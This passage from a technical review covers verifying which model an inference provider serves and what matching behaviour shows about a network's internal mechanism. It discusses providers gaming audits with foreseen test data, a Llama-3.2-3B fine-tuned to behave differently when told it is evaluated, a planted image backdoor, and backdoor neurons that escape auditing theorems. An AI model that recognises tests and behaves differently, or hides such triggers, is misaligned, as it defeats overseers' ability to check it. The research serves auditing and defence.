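Cryptographic proofs of the entire computation do not have this gap but are slow. On Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a trace, while zkLLM, a system that proves every step, took 388 seconds. The path check sends more data than zkLLM, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and reveals some of the model's weights to the customer.

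In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the computation into chunks, commit to the activations at every boundary, and then prove a random selection of the chunks in full. For Llama-2-70B, they proved three random chunks out of 161, plus the two that contain the query and the answer. The proof took 21 minutes to produce, and a verifier without the weights could check it in 46 seconds. If exactly one of the 161 chunks is wrong, an audit has a 3/161 chance of selecting it, or 1.9%. If the fault recurs in every answer, 37 independent audits give a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 give a 95% chance.

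These proofs apply to a version of the model that uses rounded integer arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests, such a version chose the same next token as the ordinary one about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the customer got what the ordinary version would have produced.

When two servers disagree and at least one is honest, another protocol from Anchuri and colleagues settles the dispute exactly with less work. Both servers commit to their traces, and a referee repeatedly halves the trace to find the first activation on which they differ. All earlier activations match, so recomputing this one shows which server is right. For a million neurons, the search takes about 20 rounds.

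### Recomputing the answer

A verifier who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model again, but the results differ slightly even when the same model produced the original answer. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on its order, and the order varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the highest-scoring token every time.

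The first method, Token-DiFR, compares the server's tokens with the verifier's. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a common way to sample is to add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. If the server and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise, so they should nearly always choose the same token. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

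When the verifier's token differs from the server's, the method measures the gap between their scores after noise is added. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the verifier picks the second token. If the server returned the first, the gap is 0.2. Rounding rarely produces large gaps, so a high average gap over many tokens suggests that the server ran something else.

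The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. The server multiplies an activation vector a, with thousands of entries, by a random matrix P that has only a few rows, and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own vector â and computes the distance

‖Pa − Pâ‖.

P sends many nonzero vectors to zero, but a random P is very unlikely to do this to any particular difference a − â. On average, P keeps a fraction k/D of the difference's squared length, where P has k rows and a has D entries.

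The table shows how well the two methods detected changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion weights. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered set-up looks more suspicious than one from the unaltered set-up. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1.

| Change | Comparing tokens | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 with 100 tokens, 0.999 with 300 | 0.991 with 1 token, above 0.999 with 2 |
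| Attention's stored keys and values in 8 bits | 0.922 with 300 tokens, 0.998 with 3,000 | 0.921 with 1 token, 0.998 with 8 |
| Wrong random seed | 0.983 with 30 tokens, above 0.999 with 100 | not designed to check sampling |
| Temperature (the amount of noise) 10% too high | 0.769 with 10,000 tokens | not designed to check sampling |

Activations reveal a change sooner because they differ even when the chosen token is the same. After a small change, over 95% of tokens often still match, so most tokens provide no evidence of it. The temperature result is poor partly because the verifier had to tolerate differences between several types of hardware. When the server and the verifier used the same set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough.

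Both methods need the weights, so customers cannot use them on their own if the company keeps its weights secret. Matching activations show only that the promised model produces those activations when it processes the text, not that it generated the text.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the token method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two behaved much as expected from their advertised precision, while the other three diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. High divergence therefore shows that a service is running a different set-up, but not necessarily a worse one.

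Verifiers may not always need to allow for rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced language model computations bit for bit, even across several types of NVIDIA processor. This requires software that avoids certain operations and a record of how the server carried out the computation.

### Why the order of events matters

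If the provider already knew the test input x when it chose the weights, a match on x is weak evidence about the model's answers to other queries. For instance, a test on (1, 2) will never reveal a change of (20, −10) to the weights of the example's first neuron.

Now suppose the provider has to commit to this altered network before the tester picks an input in a random direction. The two networks give the same output for the 31% of directions where the first neuron is off in both, and almost never otherwise. One random input therefore reveals the change with probability 69%, and three random inputs all fail to reveal it only 3% of the time. Each input's preserving set is as large as before, but the provider had to choose the weights without knowing which set they would need to be in.

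In general, let p be the share of queries on which the fixed model differs from the promised one. A random query misses the difference with probability 1 − p, so n independent queries all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of passing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The formula assumes that the check detects every difference a query produces. If it detects only half of them, p is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of passing rises to 22%.

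The number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to p:

| Share of queries on which the models differ | Random queries for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

Random probes can therefore miss differences that appear on few inputs. The hat function that eleven fixed probes missed in the previous section is nonzero only between 0.51 and 0.59. A random probe between 0 and 1 has an 8% chance of landing in that interval, so 36 random probes have a 95% chance of detecting the function. If the hat were a thousand times narrower, 300 random probes would miss it about 98% of the time.

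A rare difference can still be important, because p depends on which queries the tester draws. If a substitute gives different answers only about one uncommon disease, p might be one in a million for general questions but close to 1 for questions from people with the disease. The tester would quickly find the difference if they thought to ask about that disease.

The formula also fails if the provider can predict the test queries. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in audits of a model's accuracy in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. When the provider had seen the audit data before committing to a model, the model could score over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it proved a result about the audit data that did not hold for other data. Six of the nine published auditing schemes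 they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

The queries should stay secret during the test as well. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique to retrieve answers to a random few without revealing which ones. The audit tests fairness, and to pass with high probability, the provider has to meet its standard across the whole set.

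### What a commitment to the weights adds

Without a commitment, 300 passed checks are evidence only about whatever model answered those 300 queries. The provider could switch models the next day. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a reseller that passes their tests during one period may not stay consistent afterwards.

A commitment published before the tester draws any queries ties the test results to one set of weights. The server could still use different weights later, so later answers need to be checked against the same commitment. Passing this check links a new answer to the model the tester examined, subject to the check's error rate.

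Within each check, the server must also commit to its trace before it learns which part the customer will inspect. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, applies this rule to language model services, because a test that begins after the customer has received an answer does not show how the server produced it. Lim and Yong likewise require an outside source of randomness and a record showing that the server committed first.

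As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment is tied to particular weights, not to a product name. It does not show that the weights are good, or even that they belong to the advertised model. The customer still needs a trustworthy source, such as the model's developer, to confirm which commitment belongs to which model.

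## What matching behaviour shows about internal mechanism

A commitment ties a provider's answers to one set of weights, but it does not show how those weights produce the answers. People who study or audit a model often want to know exactly that. They ask about its mechanism: how it computes its outputs, as opposed to which outputs it gives. Outputs are much easier to collect than facts about the inside of a network, so it is tempting to infer the mechanism from them:

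1. Two models gave the same answers on the tests.
2. Models that give the same answers on the tests give the same answers on every input.
3. Models that give the same answers on every input compute them in the same way.
4. Therefore the two models compute in the same way.

Step 1 is often false as stated, because most test reports give scores instead of answers. Two models with 99% accuracy on the same thousand questions each get ten wrong, and if they miss different questions, they disagree on twenty.

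Step 2 fails for ReLU networks with any finite set of tests, as the hat function example shows. Random tests support the weaker claim that the models agree on most inputs of the kind tested, but only if neither model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

Step 3 fails even for someone who knows the whole function. Braun and colleagues drastically changed a network's hidden activations without changing its outputs. For a simpler example, suppose two networks each add three numbers, a, b and c. The first network computes a + b in a hidden neuron and then adds c, while the second computes b + c in a hidden neuron and then adds a. Both networks give the same output for every input.

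Whether step 3 fails in a given case also depends on what counts as "the same way". Reordering a network's neurons changes its list of activations, but few people would call the result a new mechanism. The two adders differ more, because only one of them computes a + b as an intermediate step.

### Which claims an experiment can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials this takes. The mechanism, θ, is the rule that takes a system from one state to the next, and the paper considers claims of the form F(θ) > c, where F is a quantity that depends on the mechanism. The experimenter has a fixed set of actions, each of which sets the system to a chosen state, lets it run, and records some of its parts. A certificate of level α is a procedure that may declare the claim true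 after any trial, and does so with probability at most α if the claim is false.

Everything then depends on the information distance from θ to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a · KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here P_θ^a is the distribution of the results of action a, w_a is the share of trials that use that action, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given falsifying mechanism θ′, the sum measures how much an average trial helps tell θ from θ′. The infimum selects the falsifying mechanisms that are hardest to tell from θ, and the maximum selects the best division of trials among the actions.

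If D* = 0, no certificate declares the claim true with probability above α, however many trials the experimenter runs. The claim may be true, but the chance of certifying it is no higher than the chance of error that the procedure already allows. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials on average. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as α shrinks.

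For example, suppose the claim is that an experiment succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The closest false alternative is a rate of exactly 90%, so D* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102. With α = 5%, the minimum is 293 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,230, because it grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%.

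A claim about a network's mechanism can hold by a wide margin and still take many trials to certify. Some quantities jump when the mechanism changes slightly, so a mechanism near a jump can be very close to one that makes the claim false. In one family of small networks, a quantity stayed about 0.39 above the claimed threshold of 0.5 right up to such a jump, but halving the distance to the jump still quadrupled the number of trials needed.

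### Two systems with the same outputs

The information distance can also be zero for a true claim if the experiment never involves the relevant part of the system. He and colleagues construct a pair of systems to show this. The first has four on/off units that feed back into one another. At every step, a unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on, though it makes an error 15 to 22% of the time. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later.

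Without errors, this output would always equal the input, because the input reaches the other three units and returns through all of them, while the starting state of each other unit returns through two and cancels. With errors, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units' starting states.

The second system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it and gets it right about 69.7% of the time. After two steps, the third unit matches the first unit's starting state if both copies were right or both were wrong. This again happens 57.8% of the time.

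The two systems differ in integrated information, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. It measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states is lost under the least damaging cut into parts. It is 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain, which has no feedback. If one only sets the input and reads the output after two steps, D* = 0, so no number of trials can establish that the first system's value is above zero. Recording one of its internal units gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

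These two systems match only at that delay, so comparing them after one step or three would tell them apart. More generally, for any network with feedback and any one chosen delay, a network without feedback can match it at that delay by using a separate layer of units for each step.

### Copying activations from one run into another

In a trained network, He and colleagues study which parts carry the answer to a task. They use interchange intervention, an existing method that copies activations from one run into another. One of their tasks for language models begins with a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. The test works as follows:

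1. Take this base prompt and a donor prompt that repeats "Mary" instead of "John". The right answers are now "Mary" for the base and "John" for the donor.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the outputs of a chosen set S of attention heads at the last token.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, but replace the outputs of those heads with the saved ones. Everything else comes from the base prompt.
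4. Count a success if the model now prefers "John".
5. Repeat with many pairs of prompts. The share of successes is μ_S.

If μ_S is above a threshold τ, such as 0.9, the set S is sufficient to carry the answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

The intervention distinguishes the two adders. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 2, 3) as the donor, the first network's hidden neuron has the value 4 + 2 = 6 on the donor. Copying it into the base run gives 6 + 3 = 9, the donor's answer. In the second network, the hidden neuron is 2 + 3 = 5 on both inputs, so copying it leaves the output at 6.

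Recording the hidden neurons would also distinguish these two networks, because their values differ on the base. But suppose the second network has a spare neuron that computes a + b and has an outgoing weight of zero. We would then find a + b in recordings of both networks, but copying its value from the donor would change the output only in the network that uses it. We therefore need to intervene to learn whether the output depends on the information we find in a recording.

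He and colleagues found a subtler case in their networks of on–off units. A unit's fidelity is 1 if it never errs and 0 if it ignores its inputs. When two units are hidden, recordings of the others, however long, determine only the product of the hidden units' fidelities, so fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 look the same as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen state once per trial is enough to tell such pairs apart.

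Intervention is also limited because taking some heads' activations from one prompt and the rest from another may create a combination that the model never produces by itself. A high μ_S shows that these heads can carry the answer into the rest of the network, but it doesn't show how earlier layers worked out the answer.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in 1 network.

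The next comparison covered six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five were trained with a single recipe and differed only in random seed. The table gives each model's accuracy on the task with two names, and the success rate of the best sets of heads drawn from its 14 most influential.

| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best set of two | Best set of three |
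|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two. At 0.95, two of the five seed models also need three. This second difference depends largely on the choice of threshold, since the best pairs range only from 90.5% to 97.5%. The gap between GPT-2 small and the rest is much harder to dismiss, because no pair of its heads succeeds half the time.

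Circuits of different sizes can implement the same algorithm. For example, replacing one head with two copies that each contribute half the output leaves the function unchanged but can raise the number of heads needed. These results show that accuracy does not determine how a model distributes a computation over its parts, but they do not establish whether the models carry out different steps.

### Certifying claims about larger models

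Larger models have too many sets of heads to test them all, so He and colleagues searched for promising sets in seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, across three tasks. Before running each test on fresh pairs of prompts, they wrote down the claim, of the form "at most k heads suffice", and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

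Showing that no smaller set of heads suffices takes far more interventions than showing that a given set does, because the test has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about a thousand interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two findings together determined the circuit size exactly. To recall the capital of a country, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights need three heads and the 1.5-billion-weight model needs two, although all three models are almost perfectly accurate.

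The usual practice is to measure each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare the best rate with the threshold. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still gave a false positive 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates gave no such false positives in 3,600 trials on the six smaller models.

The same method works for a safety behaviour. In five models that refused 65 to 91% of harmful requests, 120 to 200 queries were enough to certify that the refusals depend on one direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction cut refusals to at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, and adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless ones. The test counts a refusal whenever the first 12 tokens contain a refusal phrase, so it measures only how a reply begins. Even so, the refusal rate alone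 could not have shown this dependence.

All these certificates cover prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and the network could use other heads on a different kind of prompt. Having the weights makes the experiments easier to run, but they are still needed because there are too many prompts to try them all.

### When a model can recognise a test

Random queries show how a model behaves in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way during the test. If its behaviour changes when it detects signs of a test, no number of queries will reveal the difference.

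Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, builds a theorem around this problem. A hypothesis θ specifies how a model would act in every possible interaction, and alignment is a property of θ as a whole. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Finite testing.** The evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many interactions.
- **Conditional behaviour.** Some of the possible hypotheses let the model's actions depend on signals that are correlated with testing.
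- **Hidden divergence.** At least two hypotheses agree on every tested interaction and differ on others.

Under these assumptions, no test based only on behaviour can distinguish those two hypotheses. Both give the same probability to every action in the tested interactions, and therefore to every possible set of results, so any rule for interpreting the results has the same probability of reaching a given conclusion under either hypothesis.

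The proof is short because the assumption of hidden divergence already provides the indistinguishable pair, as with the hat function. The proof does not use the assumption about conditional behaviour, but that assumption explains why more testing of the same kind may not help.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that suggests a partial remedy, which is to make tests hard for the model to recognise. If the signals available to the model carry I nats of information about whether it is in a test, the total variation distance between its action probabilities in tests and in use is at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, this limit is 10 percentage points. With I = 0, the model's overall behaviour must be the same in both settings, though a finite test can still miss rare failures.

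To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to give one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in ordinary use. On new prompts it chose the intended label every time. But when the instructions were paraphrased, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its replies contained no valid label.

The experiment was meant only to show that ordinary training can produce a switch of this kind, and it does. It provides little evidence about how often models acquire one without a researcher putting it there. The switch was also fragile, so a tester who rephrased the instructions would probably have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour implies deception, or that behavioural tests are useless.

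The proposed solution is to observe internal activations as well as actions. This helps if the two hypotheses produce different activations during the tests, but they may not, because networks that compute different functions can have the same execution trace on every test, as in the earlier example of the hat function with two hidden layers.

### Comparing functions through their weights

Comparing weights requires no test inputs, so it cannot miss behaviour that tests fail to trigger. However, networks with different weights can compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* by changing the architecture. Each hidden neuron in their networks multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Every output is then a polynomial in the inputs, and two polynomials are the same function exactly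 when their coefficients match.

One network might have a single hidden neuron that computes (x + y)(x − y). Another might have two hidden neurons, one computing x · x and the other y · y, and subtract the second output from the first. Their weights are very different, but both networks compute x² − y².

Tensor similarity treats the coefficients of two such networks as two long vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them. It weights the coefficients so that this cosine equals the normalised average product of the networks' outputs over normally distributed inputs. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly 1 when one function is a positive multiple of the other. A recursive calculation goes through the layers one at a time, which avoids writing out a deep network's enormous list of coefficients.

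In one experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network on photographs of house numbers, then planted a backdoor meant to make it classify any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separated networks saved before the backdoor was added from those saved after. The score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

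| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs gave the clearest signal when the images contained the diamond trigger, but this test requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity can be measured without knowing the trigger, though it requires an earlier, clean network for comparison.

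The largest model in these experiments was a two-layer attention network trained on ordinary text. The method does not apply to networks that use ReLU or softmax, as nearly all current large models do. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multiplicative networks perform about as well as standard ones, but so far only a minority of models use them.

Tensor similarity fixes step 2 of the argument from tests to mechanism but does not change step 3. It gives the two networks for x² − y² a score of 1, although one computes (x + y)(x − y) and the other squares x and y separately and then subtracts. Comparing the networks part by part would come closer to comparing mechanisms, but only if someone has already decided which parts correspond.

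### From one input to its neighbourhood

Researchers often describe a mechanism after watching a model process particular inputs, so the description might not hold for slightly different ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend such a finding from one input to every input within a small distance. They let every coordinate of every token's starting vector change by at most ε, and calculate a set that encloses all the scores an attention head could then produce. If the same token has the highest score throughout this set, they certify it as the head's main target for the whole neighbourhood.

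They also certify how much attention goes to chosen tokens and how concentrated the attention is. These calculations rely on a head's attention weights adding up to 1. Suppose the main target's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, a rival's is between 0.2 and 0.5, and a third token's is between 0.1 and 0.3. Taken separately, the ranges allow the target and rival to tie at 0.5. But the target and third token together take at least 0.6, so the rival can have at most 0.4, which is always less than the target.

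An earlier study had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, they could certify the main target in all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but in only one for head 0.1. With ε = 0.002, they could certify it in none for either head. On the unaltered sentences, head 0.10 already showed the expected pattern in all 60 and head 0.1 in only 36, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe it as invisible to inspection of single inputs.

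The table gives the share of main targets certified in larger tests. A search for counterexamples gives an upper limit on this share, since no method can certify a target that the search has changed.

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Upper limit from search | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | about 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 seconds |
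| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 45 minutes |

The first-layer results are proven. For later layers, the calculation relies on an error estimate from samples, enlarged by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues also have a fully proven bound, but it is looser. They searched for counterexamples to the sampled version and found none in 450 tests.

These neighbourhoods are so small that the certificates for GPT-2 cover no other sentence. By the paper's calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. In a much smaller model, the researchers certified a region containing five paraphrases of a sentence, which comes closer to supporting a general claim about a mechanism.

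A stable attention pattern is also not evidence that the head matters. In a toy model with 1,218 weights, the head with the more stable attention was the dispensable one. The useful head was less stable because its attention had to follow the content of the input.

### The case for convergence

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) defend something close to step 3 in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should resemble one another internally. They aim to explain why trained networks often resemble brains, but the theorems apply to any two networks of the right kind.

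The theorems relate two degrees of similarity between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the preactivations of one into those of the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match one to one, up to order and scale.

The first theorem is that weak alignment in two adjacent layers implies strong alignment for every neuron the task uses. The task uses a ReLU neuron if some task inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer depends on it. Such a neuron creates a crease in the next layer's preactivations, where their slope changes. A linear map can neither create nor remove a crease, so the other network must have one in the same place. It therefore needs a neuron that switches on and off at the same boundary.

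Suppose a layer has d neurons, and any network of the same architecture must use at least m of them to solve the task. Then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if the task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60% have a counterpart.

The second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If the earlier layers are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron is redundant, strong alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights. This fits the earlier results on identifiable ReLU networks, whose function determines their weights up to reordering and rescaling. Inferring mechanism from function can therefore be sound for networks without redundancy.

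### Do large trained models meet the conditions?

Nobody has measured m for a large model. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is probably a sizeable fraction of the width, because larger models keep predicting better and so seem to use their extra neurons. That is suggestive, but a larger network might also improve because it is easier to train. Yamins and Nayebi suggest pruning and retraining at reduced width as ways to find out.

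Minimality is more doubtful, because large networks have room for duplicate neurons and for groups whose effects cancel, and ordinary training does not rule these out. Duplicates are only a limited problem for the theory, because strong alignment does not depend on how many copies of a neuron each network has. Two strongly aligned networks could therefore have circuits of different sizes. The two-head and three-head circuits in the GPT-2 family do not refute contravariance, because the theory does not predict equal counts. The 30 recurrent networks are not a counterexample either, because the theory predicts varied solutions for easy tasks, and tracking parity over six bits is easy.

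Training doesn't pick weights at random, so the exceptions to Yamins and Nayebi's theorem could matter even though they have zero volume. Noisy gradient descent, for example, can produce lined-up neurons, an arrangement that also has zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour these particular exceptions, but they leave the question open.

Real networks also agree only approximately. For that case, the guaranteed share of neurons that match to an accuracy θ (here a number between 0 and 1) is

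1 − e² · ΠL² / ((1 − θ)² · d),

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step backwards. With ten steps, L = 2 at each, θ = 0.9 and d = 1,000, the mismatch must be below about 0.002 to guarantee that even half the neurons match. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for any standard architecture, so it is unknown whether the bound guarantees anything for a real model.

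The available evidence is mixed on whether networks that behave alike also have similar activations. Studies that Yamins and Nayebi cite found similar activation patterns at the same relative depth across dozens of language models. But Huang and colleagues' altered ViT-S behaved much like the original even though their hidden activations were no longer similar. The similarity measure they used does not allow for every linear map, so the two networks might still be weakly aligned.

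In transformers, the theory guarantees matching neurons in the feed-forward blocks and matching attention heads, up to the symmetries inside each head. It guarantees only weak alignment in the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to correspond there.

For audits, the most serious limitation is that the theorems cover only neurons the task uses. A backdoor neuron that stays off on every ordinary input creates no crease there, so a clean network need not contain a matching neuron. Two models could therefore satisfy all the theorems' conditions on ordinary inputs and match in every neuron the task uses, even if only one of them contains the backdoor neuron an auditor is looking for.
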